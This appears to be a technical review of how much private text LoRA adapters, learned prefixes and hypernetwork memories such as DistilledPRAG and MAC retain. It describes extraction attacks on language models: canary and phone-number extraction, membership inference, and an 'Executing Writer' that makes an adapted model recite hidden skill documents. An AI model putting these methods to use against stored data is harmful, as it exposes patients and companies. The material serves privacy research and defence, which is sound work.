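Chen and colleagues designed DistilledPRAG to protect documents. They consider a user who keeps private documents locally but wants answers from a language model on a cloud server. With ordinary RAG, the user would have to upload the retrieved text. DistilledPRAG instead gives the server an adapter and a masked version of the text, in which the same meaningless token replaces every document token.

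Suppose the clinic uses it and the nurse asks about Ms Calloway's medication. A keyword search on the clinic's computer finds three relevant letters. A generator joins the letters and turns them into one adapter. The server receives the adapter, the nurse's question and the row of masks, and returns an answer. To keep the letters from the server, the clinic has to run both the search and the generator itself.

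Chen and colleagues train the generator on 289,079 questions and answers about Wikipedia articles. The teacher is the model with the articles in its input, and the student is the same model with masks and an adapter. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_gen + 0.5 L_cos + 0.1 L_KL

L_gen is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. L_cos compares the student's and teacher's hidden states in each layer, weighting later layers more, and L_KL compares their probabilities for the answer. Removing L_cos and L_KL lowered the average F1 score with Llama 3 8B from 36.1 to 30.0.

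The masks improve accuracy because they keep the input in the form the model normally receives in RAG. When Chen and colleagues left them out, the average F1 score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 28.3 to 23.3. But because there is one mask for each token, the server can see how long the retrieved letters are, and the model has to process as many positions as it would with the full text. Llama 3 8B took an average of 0.81 seconds to answer, compared with 0.52 for ordinary RAG.

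The server can still see private details, since the nurse's question may name Ms Calloway and the answer may name her drug. The server's operator also holds the adapter and the model it belongs to, so they could ask questions the nurse never asked. L_cos adds another risk because it trains the student to have hidden states like those of a model with the letters in its input. If the states matched exactly at every position, the operator could rebuild the text from them. However, the match is only approximate, and Chen and colleagues had little success reconstructing documents from the adapters themselves.

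### Who reads the plain text

The table shows what each method stores and when it needs the document in readable form.

| Method | What the system stores | What reads the plain text | Need for the originals later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric RAG | One adapter per document | The model that writes the questions, once | Yes, if the search uses the text |
| Cartridges | A trained KV cache | The model that holds the conversations, repeatedly before and during training | None |
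| MAC | 24 vectors per document | The encoder, once | None, unless combined with RAG |
| Doc-to-LoRA | One adapter per document | The frozen model, once | None |
| DistilledPRAG | The original text | The search program and generator, for every question | Yes |

DistilledPRAG makes a new adapter for every question, so the clinic must keep the original letters for it to search and encode. It therefore offers no protection against someone who steals the clinic's files. MAC and Doc-to-LoRA would let the clinic delete a letter after encoding it, but a provider that did the encoding would still see the letter.

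Methods that train on each document also create new text. The questions and answers for parametric RAG, or the conversations for a Cartridge, may state the diagnosis outright. A clinic that deleted the letter but kept the training data would still have the letter's main facts in readable form.

Keeping the originals has practical advantages. The adapters described here fit only the model they were made for, so a clinic that switched to a new model would need to encode its letters again. A doctor may also need to check the exact wording. Many organisations would probably keep the text, so the parameters would be an additional copy.

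### Accuracy compared with reading the text

The comparisons below show how well models answered questions with the text in their input and with only the learned parameters. The tests cover Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), stories (NarrativeQA), scientific papers (QASPER) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). All scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, but are comparable only within a row.

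| Method | Model | Test | Text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' adapters | Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 72.2 | 46.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues' adapters | Qwen2.5 7B | NarrativeQA | 46.6 | 27.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | SQuAD | 86.9 | 71.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | QASPER | 38.4 | 20.5 |
| CLIK | Qwen3 4B | SQuAD | 71.1 | 46.3 |
| CLIK | Qwen3 4B | HotpotQA | 65.2 | 28.7 |
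| DistilledPRAG | Llama 3 8B | Average of four collections | 33.8 | 36.1 |

In the rows for Zheng and colleagues and DistilledPRAG, both systems had to search for the right documents, so the text column shows ordinary RAG. In the other rows, the researchers supplied the right document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLIK, a newer hypernetwork designed to generate the adapter for all layers jointly.

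Except for DistilledPRAG, methods using the learned parameters scored well below those using the text. The gap was even larger for MAC, which scored a third as high on newspaper questions as keyword search with the full text. Rounding numbers to 4 bits during training caused part of MAC's shortfall, but using 16 bits raised its F1 score only from 23.90 to 26.25.

DistilledPRAG's lead over RAG comes entirely from 2WikiMultihopQA, whose training documents Chen and colleagues used to train their generator. DistilledPRAG averaged 33.3 across that collection's four kinds of question, and RAG averaged 26.7. On the four test sets from the other three collections, RAG averaged 40.9 and DistilledPRAG 38.9. RAG was clearly better on PopQA, a test of individual facts, where it scored 33.0 to DistilledPRAG's 25.6. A clinic asks mostly for individual facts, so its results might look more like those on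 PopQA.

Small models can also make parametric memory look better than it is, because they handle long inputs badly. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues' adapters slightly outperformed RAG on both tests in the table. With the 7-billion-parameter model, RAG was far ahead because its scores rose much more than the adapters' did.

A low F1 score does not always mean that the facts are missing. In the SQuAD test of Zhong and colleagues, their retrained version of Doc-to-LoRA had an F1 score of 29.6. But its recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response, was 79.1%, compared with 81.7% for CLIK and 89.6% for the model with the passage in its input. Doc-to-LoRA's responses usually included the right words but surrounded them with many others, which lowers F1. Some matches could come from general knowledge or from the length of the responses. Still,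 a receptionist looking for Ms Calloway's diagnosis could find it in a long answer, so a low F1 score is weak evidence that a memory prevents leaks.

Fallahpour and colleagues found that, on questions about stories, their 16 vectors did better than RAG with 50 chunks when the question began with "why" or "how", but worse when it began with "who" or "which". They suggest that compression preserves the general meaning but loses exact names. If the same held for medical letters, the memory might keep the account of the seizures but mix up the patients. Such errors would protect Ms Calloway's privacy, but they would also make the system unsafe to use.

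Cartridges are the clearest exception to this loss of accuracy, since they matched a model given the full text. They also took the most computation per text. Of the methods described here, they best preserve a document's usefulness, so they also come closest to giving an attacker the same answers as the original.

### Why the compressed version can be larger than the text

In a model with L layers of width d, a learned prefix of p positions has one key and one value of d numbers for each position in each layer. It therefore contains

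p × 2 × L × d numbers

For 12 positions in a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, such as LLaMA-2 7B, this gives 12 × 2 × 32 × 4,096, or about 3.1 million numbers. MAC uses 24 positions with LLaMA-2 7B, so the frozen model receives about 6.3 million numbers.

The memory bank holds fewer numbers than the full prefix, because MAC expands the vectors into keys and values only after merging them. In *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026) give the size of each stored item as the number of positions times the width of the model, which is 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 numbers for LLaMA-2 7B. They measured 87.56 megabytes for 200 news articles, or about 0.44 megabytes each. This is close to the 0.39 megabytes that 98,304 numbers occupy at 32 bits each, and far from the 25 megabytes that the full prefix would need.

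A text of 512 tokens takes only about 2 kilobytes. The next table compares this size with the sizes of several parametric forms, assuming 16 bits per number.

| Form | Numbers stored | Approximate size | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 512 tokens | – | 2 KB | 1 |
| MAC, as stored in the bank | 98,304 | 0.2 MB | 100 times |
| CLIK, small version | 1.47 million | 2.9 MB | 1,400 times |
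| MAC, expanded into a full prefix | 6.3 million | 12.6 MB | 6,100 times |
| CLIK, full version | 21.2 million | 42 MB | 21,000 times |
| KV cache of the text in LLaMA-2 7B | 134 million | 268 MB | 131,000 times |

With MAC's prefix, the model processes 24 positions instead of 512, which saves time and working memory. The prefix is smaller than the KV cache, but its stored vectors take up about 100 times as much space as the words. Cartridges are also much larger than their source text. Those made for a grammar textbook of the Kalamang language ranged from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes, while the textbook's 484,000 tokens are about 2 megabytes of text. All of these forms are large enough to hold the complete document, so their size doesn't guarantee that anything was lost.

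Katraouras and Rafailidis made a memory smaller than the text. They modified MAC to replace each vector with the nearest entry in a shared list of 512 vectors, called a codebook, and store only the entry's number. The growth of their memory bank implies that each document needs 24 of these numbers. Each number takes 9 bits, so a document takes 24 × 9 = 216 bits, or 27 bytes. The codebook comes from training documents and contains nothing about letters added later.

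Katraouras and Rafailidis's version stores a document in 27 bytes (216 bits), which is too small to hold a 400-word letter word for word. With LLaMA-2 7B, it still answered news questions better than MAC, with an F1 score of 25.33 against 20.44. They also added a small trained adapter to the model, which may account for the improvement. But if 216 bits were enough to reach this score, most of MAC's 98,304 numbers did little for accuracy. Those numbers could still hold details of a letter that an attacker might extract.

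## How much of a document can learned parameters hold?

An attacker with only the stored parameters cannot recover more information about a document than the parameters contain. This limit holds for every attack, including any not yet invented, so a memory too small to hold Ms Calloway's letter cannot reveal all of it. But the letter's most sensitive facts take up very little space, and most parametric memories are much larger than the documents they replace.

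### Why no attack can exceed the limit

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a random decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The entropy H(X) of an unknown text X is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to write it down. If Θ stands for the stored parameters, the information they hold about the text is the uncertainty they remove:

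I(X; Θ) = H(X) − H(X | Θ)

The attacker computes a reconstruction Y from Θ. Whatever program they run, and however long they run it,

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Θ) ≤ H(Θ) ≤ size of the stored file in bits

The inequality on the left is the data-processing inequality, which means that no calculation on the parameters can add information about the letter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a model trained on many independent records. The total amount the model memorizes about the separate records is at most H(Θ), so once the model is full, it can memorize more about one record only by keeping less about others.

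The limit also applies to guessing. If a secret has N equally likely values, a k-bit file can raise the chance of a correct first guess from 1/N to at most 2ᵏ/N. Ten bits about a ten-digit number could improve the odds from one in ten billion to about one in ten million at best.

This reasoning covers only what the attacker learns from the parameters. The attacker may also be able to fill in missing details from the clinic's search index, another letter about the same patient, or general knowledge.

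### Measuring capacity with random text

Learned parameters hold less information than their file size allows, because training doesn't use every bit of every number. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the models could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

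Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied this method to adapters:

1. They draw sequences of 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048 tokens. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704.
2. They train an adapter on a set of these sequences while the model underneath stays frozen.
3. For each sequence x, they compute how many bits the adapted model would need to encode it, ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the sequence.
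4. They count the saving as memorized bits, m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)).
5. They add up m(x) over the whole set, repeat the test with sets of different sizes, and take the largest total as the adapter's capacity.

If the model gives the right token a probability of one half at every position, encoding the sequence takes 64 bits, and the adapter has memorized 640 bits. The sequences have to be random because a model can often predict real text without having seen it. For example, "epilepsy" is a good guess after "temporal lobe". Random tokens can't be guessed this way, and on sequences outside the training set, the measured saving stayed below a quarter of a bit.

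The table shows the results for a small frozen model with 2.2 million parameters after the longest training. Feed-forward layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. Prompt tuning, the simplest kind of learned prefix, trains vectors that go in front of the input.

| What Tan and colleagues trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
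| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

An adapter's capacity depends on its position in the model as well as its size. The difference was greater on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly published half-billion-parameter model, where an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter and one of similar size on the attention layers stored 0.53. An attention adapter affects predictions less directly, through averages over earlier tokens.

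The frozen model's knowledge of language hardly affected how much the adapter could store. Tan and colleagues attached the rank-16 adapter to a model with random weights, and at first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the model's outputs were too weak to make any token likely. When they also trained one extra number that scaled the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the trained model with the same change.

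These measurements are lower bounds on capacity. Storage was still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time, and a better training method might fit more. A company that wants to prove its adapters can't contain a document has to use the file size, at 16 or 32 bits per parameter, as the limit, because the measured 2 to 3.4 bits indicate only what ordinary training is likely to achieve.

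Giving an adapter too much to learn can also stop it from storing anything measurable. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter stored 54% of the information in 3,200 random sequences, but with 6,400 sequences and the same training time, it stored none by the same measure. However, this measure ignores sequences that the adapter has only partly learned.

### Letters, phone numbers and diagnoses

The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had about 550,000 parameters and stored 2.22 bits in each:

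550,000 × 2.22 ≈ 1.2 million bits

How much text this represents depends on how well the model predicts the text without the adapter, because the adapter needs to store only what the model would get wrong. If each token takes 4 bits to store, a document of 4,096 tokens takes 16,384 bits, and the adapter can hold about 74 such documents, or about 575 letters as long as Ms Calloway's. When Tan and colleagues trained the adapter four times as long, it stored 2.53 bits per parameter, enough for about 85 documents.

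Adapters for larger models can hold far more data. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 10 megabytes of random data, or about 38,000 letters under the same assumption.

The most sensitive parts of a letter need very little of this:

| Information | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
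|---|---|---|
| Whether the letter is in the memory | 1 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses | 10 | 5 |
| A ten-digit phone number | 33 | 17 |
| The whole letter, 530 tokens | 2,120 | 1,060 |
| A document of 4,096 tokens | 16,384 | 8,192 |

The rate of 2 bits is an average over large adapters, and a practical memory would have far more than 17 parameters. But the comparison shows why a small capacity is weak protection. The modified version of MAC that stores each document in 27 bytes (216 bits) has room for only about a tenth of Ms Calloway's letter, but that is enough space for her phone number six times.

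The size of a memory doesn't show which information it keeps. A memory with 40 spare bits might hold the phone number or a few words of the greeting, depending on what training rewarded.

### Secrets planted in the training data

Tan and colleagues also tested what an adapter stores when it is trained for another purpose. They trained a rank-4 adapter to read fields from invented personnel records, with the answer always present in the record. They planted secrets among these examples whose answers appeared only as training targets, such as "49" for one user's code. Eighteen secrets were random two-digit codes, which carry 6.6 bits each, and 36 were random eight-digit numbers, which carry 26.4 bits each.

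After three passes through the data with supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce the given answer, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit numbers. For an eight-digit number that appeared once in the data, it stored an average of 4.5 of the 26.4 bits, so a single guess would have about a one in four million chance of being right. The adapter stored 18.9 bits when the number appeared four times. When it appeared 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits, and the chance rose to roughly one in six.

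Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets' bits. In this kind of training, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, so it can learn a secret only after producing it by chance. It never produced any of the eight-digit numbers. For a two-digit code planted 64 times, at most ten of its 1,536 answers were correct. Training made the code slightly more probable, but no more probable than it would be under random guessing among all two-digit codes, so none of its bits counted as stored.

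This finding is little reassurance about parametric memories, because they are trained with supervision. Parametric RAG and MAC train on given answers, and context distillation trains on the teacher's probabilities for every token. An adapter that learned about the letter only through rewards for right answers would probably never learn Ms Calloway's phone number.

### A whole text in one trained vector

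Prompt tuning's 0.19 bits per parameter might suggest that learned prefixes hold little. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found much higher rates when a vector had only one text to store. They place a trainable vector m in front of a text t₁, …, t_N, keep the language model frozen, and adjust m to minimise

−Σ log p(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

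The vector m holds whatever the model needs to predict the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector of 4,096 numbers was enough to recover texts of 1,568 tokens, almost three times the length of the clinic letter. A text counted as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one.

Kuratov and colleagues found the same limit with fan fiction published after October 2024, when the model already existed, so memorization during training does not explain it. One vector still held 792 tokens of random words, which no model could have learned to predict. Several vectors hold more. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, sixteen vectors stored a text of 7,168 tokens.

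A text fitted into the vector when its total information, measured by the model's own predictions, stayed below a threshold that varied by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector contributed about 4,900 bits on book extracts and 4,500 on random words. That is more than 1.1 bits per number in the vector, about six times the 0.19 in Tan and colleagues' prompt-tuning test, where one set of vectors had to serve 64 sequences at once in a tiny model. Their figure therefore applies to that set-up and is not a general limit on learned prefixes.

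The book extracts also allow a rough check on the assumption of 4 bits per token. The information a vector added, divided by the number of tokens in the longest text it could hold, is about 3 bits per token for the largest model and 5 for the smallest. Medical letters may need more bits per token, since names, dates and doses are hard to predict.

In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) independently found the same effect, counting a passage as recovered only if every token was correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered all 60 test passages, including Spanish web pages that averaged 237 tokens. With GPT-2, a much smaller model, they recovered none of the longer passages. Training a vector for a passage of about 200 tokens took around two minutes on one graphics processor.

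In both studies, the trained vector made the model recite the text. Sastre and Rosá could not get the model to do anything else with the text, such as answer questions, though they suggest further training might make this possible. Such a vector would be a poor memory for the clinic's assistant, but a thief would need only the vector and the openly published model to read the letter word for word.

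### Why one-pass encoders store less

Networks that compute the parameters for a new document in a single pass, such as MAC and Doc-to-LoRA, fall far short of the limits for trained vectors. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders typically preserve a text completely only up to about ten tokens per vector. MAC compresses as many as 512 tokens into 24 vectors, or about 21 tokens per vector. Sastre and Rosá cite an encoder that compressed passages of around 200 tokens into a single vector for a Llama model of similar size. The reconstructed text scored about 0.6 on a measure of shared words, where an exact copy scores 1.

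*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) tested a likely reason, which is that training a vector involves feedback. After each step, the loss shows which tokens the model still gets wrong, and the next step can correct them. A one-pass encoder gets no such feedback. The difference is like that between vec2text's first guess and its later corrections.

They compared the two ways of writing using the same small model and eight-vector memory. The stored text was a list of pairs, each linking a two-character key to a two-character value. The model then had to give the value for a key without seeing the list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

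| Number of pairs | One pass | One training step | Five training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 16 | 45.5 | 96.3 | 100 |
| 32 | 44.3 | 86.9 | 99.9 |
| 96 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 88.4 |

Letting the one-pass encoder reread the list did not reliably help. With 32 pairs, encoders that read the list two to five times were all less accurate than the one that read it once. Each pass replaced the memory instead of correcting it.

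GradMem's advantage was less consistent on real language. On questions about single Wikipedia sentences, it gave the exact answer 54.9% of the time with more training steps and 38.1% with fewer, compared with 42.6% for the one-pass encoder. The encoder did better on stories where an answer depended on three separate facts.

Hypernetworks may therefore lose much of a letter even though their output has room for it. This loss protects the letter only until encoders improve, and developers want to improve them because the loss makes answers worse. One way to do so is to add a few training steps. An encoder that loses much of a letter may also still keep a particular line. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork kept a four-digit number almost perfectly once its training rewarded that.

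### Copied text after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning

A clinic could also train one adapter on its whole archive, rather than one for each letter, so that the model learns the clinic's terminology and style. Most research on memorization in adapters is about this ordinary kind of fine-tuning.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters. They trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on scientific papers and generated 1,000 samples from each model with an empty prompt. They then used a plagiarism detector to find passages copied or paraphrased from the training papers. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training data, the detector found paraphrased passages in more than half of the samples from the fully fine-tuned model. With LoRA, it found almost none at any model size or number of repetitions.

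Wang and Li also measured the embedding similarity between the samples and the training texts, and treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of memorization. With LoRA, most scores were around 0.4 to 0.5. When they trained the much larger Llama 3.1 8B on medical dialogues, fewer than five samples exceeded the threshold.

The experiment shows that LoRA models rarely recite their training data unprompted. It doesn't test what happens when someone prompts the model with a name, as a receptionist looking for Ms Calloway's phone number would. Wang and Li say that stronger extraction attacks might recover more. They also say their adapters change the attention layers, where Tan and colleagues measured the lowest capacity. On the medical dialogues, LoRA barely improved GPT-2's task scores, so the adapter may have learned little overall.

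### Exact details after one to fifty repetitions

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether an attacker who knows the text before a specific detail can recover that detail. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention and feed-forward layers of four models. The training data included 800 email addresses and phone numbers as canaries, each appearing 1 to 50 times. The attacker gave the model the text before each canary and asked it to continue. The table shows the percentage of canaries the models reproduced exactly.

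| Model | 1 time | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |

Each column used different canaries, so some might have been easier to learn than others. Noor and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 canaries at every repetition level. The extraction rate again rose, from zero after one appearance to 36% after five and 98% after fifty.

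The low rates for single appearances depend on how the developer trains the adapter. Under the settings in the table, Gemma 3 reproduced none of the canaries that had appeared only once. When Noor and colleagues instead chose settings separately for each model to perform well on its tasks, Gemma 3 reproduced 29.8% of them, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

Noor and colleagues found far more copying than Wang and Li for several reasons. Their attacker gave the model the right context, and one of the training tasks gave it practice in picking out personal details from text and writing them. Their adapters also changed the feed-forward layers. A clinic whose staff ask a model for patients' phone numbers would resemble this attack much more than free writing from an empty prompt. Differentially private training prevented every extraction in these tests but made the models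 less accurate.

### Membership inference on LoRA models

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, ran fifteen membership inference attacks on LoRA models. Their attacker has the adapter and the public model it was made for, as anyone does who downloads an adapter from a website. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But a simple text has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. Ran and colleagues correct for this by subtracting scores from before and after fine-tuning:

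score(x) = S(x; public model) − S(x; fine-tuned model)

When S is the loss, a high score means that fine-tuning helped the model with this text in particular. The same correction can improve attacks that use other signals. On medical exam questions with Llama 2 7B, it raised the best attack's AUC from 0.689 to 0.775, where guessing would give 0.5. The best AUCs for news articles and chatbot conversations were 0.765 and 0.721.

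These figures come from three passes through the training data, which Ran and colleagues chose because longer training made the models worse at predicting new text. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to a perfect score. Changing only the attention layers lowered the best AUC for news articles from 0.765 to about 0.60, which is consistent with the small capacity Tan and colleagues found in those layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, reduced the AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality.

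### How a model can reveal membership without reciting the text

Wang and Li found almost no copied text in LoRA models, while Ran and colleagues could often tell what the models had been trained on. Both results can be right, because whether a document was in the training data is a single bit of information, while the text of a letter contains thousands of bits.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes the loss on individual tokens. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 educational texts and compared it with the original model on those texts and on 10,000 others of the same kind. Fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 for texts in the training data and by 0.331 for the others. Most of the improvement came from learning the subject and style,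 and having trained on a particular text lowered its average loss per token by only a further 0.062.

This extra improvement makes each correct token about 6% more probable, assuming the usual natural logarithms. Over a text of 500 tokens, this adds up to about 45 bits. If the text would otherwise take 4 bits per token to encode, the probability that the model writes it out in full rises from 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ to about 2⁻¹⁹⁵⁵. Nobody will ever see the model produce that text by chance, but an attacker who already has the text and can read the model's probabilities can check for the 45-bit difference.

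The signal was also scattered through the texts, with no sign of memorized passages. Chen and colleagues built an attack suited to this pattern. It slides short windows over the text, checks whether fine-tuning lowered the loss in each one, and counts the windows where it did. Its AUC averaged 0.839 over eleven collections of text, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the texts absent from the fine-tuning data, it identified 14.6% of those present, up from 5.2%.

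Tan and colleagues found similarly small traces in an adapter trained on 2,000 three-digit additions. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, or about a tenth of a bit per example, although an adapter of that size has room for millions of bits. In the personnel task, an adapter of the same size stored most of the bits of the planted secrets. The adapter stored little about the additions because the model could already solve most of them, whereas it could get a secret right only by memorizing it. Similarly, a model would have to memorize Ms Calloway's phone number, but it could already predict much of the ordinary wording around it.

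A text's membership score is therefore a poor predictor of whether its secrets can be extracted. In Noor and colleagues' tests with separately chosen settings, the window attack distinguished trained from untrained canaries with an AUC above 0.96 for three of the four models. But in their main comparison, its scores predicted which of the trained canaries a model would reproduce with an AUC of 0.544, barely better than guessing. Plain loss did somewhat better, at 0.691.

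Failed membership attacks also don't prove that documents are safe, because an average over thousands of documents can hide the few that leak completely. *LEAK IT* (Maricato, 2026) studied Pythia 6.9B, whose original training data is public. Membership attacks based on the model's output added nothing significant to what a simple classifier could tell from the documents' wording alone. But when Maricato gave the model the text before an email address or phone number and sampled 32 continuations, it reproduced the exact detail for 83 of 500 documents. It did not produce those details after unrelated text, so they came from the documents in question.

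Low extraction rates for details that appear once in a large collection are a poor guide to what an adapter trained on a single document would reveal. If a clinic trains one adapter on its whole archive, Ms Calloway's phone number might appear only once among thousands of letters. An adapter trained on her letter alone can use all its capacity for that letter, and the generated questions it learns from may repeat her diagnosis dozens of times.

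## Has anyone recovered documents from compressed memories?

Researchers have recovered documents, in some cases almost word for word, mainly from adapters trained to store or recite a text. Attempts to rebuild the text from adapters trained only to answer questions or imitate behaviour have mostly failed. But an attacker who can run one of these adapters may still learn what a document says by asking it questions, even without recovering the wording.

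In all the tests below, the attacker has the learned parameters and the model they belong to. A thief who copied the clinic's adapters and downloaded an openly published base model would have both. So would a cloud provider that runs the adapters for the clinic.

### Decoders trained on DistilledPRAG adapters

Chen and colleagues, who developed DistilledPRAG, tested whether someone could turn its adapters back into text. They assumed the attacker had many documents and the adapter for each. Anyone who can use the generator could produce such pairs. They took 30,000 documents, set 100 aside for testing and used the rest to train a decoder, a T5 network that takes an adapter's parameters and outputs the document.

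They scored the reconstructions by ROUGE-2 recall, the share of neighbouring word pairs in the original that also occur in the reconstruction. For example, the original "Calloway has temporal lobe epilepsy" contains four pairs. The reconstruction "The patient has temporal lobe epilepsy" repeats three of them and scores 75%. "She suffers from epilepsy of the temporal lobe" repeats one and scores 25%, though it discloses the same diagnosis.

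After more than ten passes through the training data, recall was still no higher than 9%. Most of the output was repetitive text such as "Count of the Count of the". A second decoder, based on Llama 3.2 1B, wrote fluent text but recovered no more. Even one of the best reconstructions had the wrong names, dates and titles. A similar reconstruction of the clinic letter would give a thief plausible text about the wrong patient.

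Chen and colleagues conclude that precise private information is extremely difficult to recover from their adapters. Their test shows only that these decoders could not rebuild the documents' wording. It did not measure whether facts leak, and a model using the same adapters answers questions about the documents almost as well as one using ordinary RAG. The answers got worse when they replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, so the adapters do pass on facts from the documents.

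### Skill documents recovered by running the adapter

An attack's success can depend on how the attacker uses the adapter. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues compared several methods in *From LoRA to Language* (2026), testing them on agent skills, documents that tell a model how to handle a type of task, such as reviewing code. They wanted to make adapters easier to inspect, but a thief could use the same methods to copy a company's private instructions.

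In the main test, a hypernetwork produced a rank-8 adapter for each skill. Swadha and colleagues trained their recovery methods on about 11,000 skills and tested them on 37 others. A judge model scored each recovered document by how many of the original's key instructions it contained, with half credit for partial matches.

One method, like Chen and colleagues' T5 decoder, took the adapter's parameters as input. A network converted all the parameters into a short set of vectors, and a language model used these to generate the document. A separate program analysed the adapter to find keywords and similar lines from other skills, which were also given to the language model.

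The other method, the Executing Writer, runs the adapter. It loads the adapter into its base model and adds a second small adapter, the writer, which makes the combined model write out the document. Training looks for the writer parameters φ that minimise

average over documents s of −log p_{θ+Δ(s)+φ}( s | "Write the SKILL.md document" )

where θ stands for the base model's parameters and Δ(s) for the adapter of document s. Both stay frozen, so the writer learns only how to get the adapted model to write down what it holds.

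As a control, Swadha and colleagues repeated each attack with the adapter for a different skill. The table shows the percentage of key instructions recovered.

| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters read as data | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Executing Writer | 38.7 | 1.5 |
| Executing Writer with keywords and similar lines | 43.7 | 1.3 |

Reading the parameters as data recovered almost a quarter of the instructions, whether the adapter was the right one or the wrong one, because the language model relied on the keywords and similar lines. Swadha and colleagues estimate that reading the parameters contributed about one bit per 1,000 tokens of the document, while running the adapter contributed about 2,000 bits compared with using no adapter.

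About 39% of the statements in the recovered documents had no support in the originals, and an attacker would not know which ones. Recovery was about 60% when scored with a second, more lenient judge model.

Recovery was much better from adapters trained to print their document after a trigger phrase. On 41 skills from a public benchmark, the Executing Writer recovered 90% to 93% of the prose from rank-64 adapters. It also recovered 91% to 94% of identifiers such as file paths and commands, which, like Ms Calloway's phone number, are of little use with one character wrong. Anyone who knew the trigger phrase could get the exact document from the adapter without the Executing Writer.

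Swadha and colleagues then used context distillation to make adapters for the same 41 skills, with about 240 generated requests for each. These adapters learned only from answers, so they were never trained to reproduce the document. The Executing Writer recovered only 1% to 2% of the prose from them, less than the 8% it scored with a wrong adapter.

The distilled adapters had nevertheless learned much of what the skills taught. On tasks that depended on the skills, they gave the base model 47% to 58% of the improvement it got from the full document. The writer had been trained only on adapters made by the hypernetwork, which may partly explain why it failed on the distilled ones. In a smaller test, a writer trained on 45 distilled adapters recovered about 7% of held-out documents, compared with 1% when given the wrong adapter.

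### What the weights reveal without a single question

An attacker can also learn something about the training text without running the adapter. Adapters for different skills are mostly alike, so Swadha and colleagues subtracted the part they share and used the model's vocabulary to translate the rest into words. Of the 40 strongest words for each adapter, 73% occurred in its own document, compared with 11% in other test documents. Another program matched all 37 test adapters to the right documents among 237 candidates.

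If this worked as well on medical letters, a thief might find "seizure" or "epilepsy" among the strongest words for Ms Calloway's adapter. An insurer with a copy of the letter could find out whether one of the stolen adapters was made from it, which amounts to membership inference.

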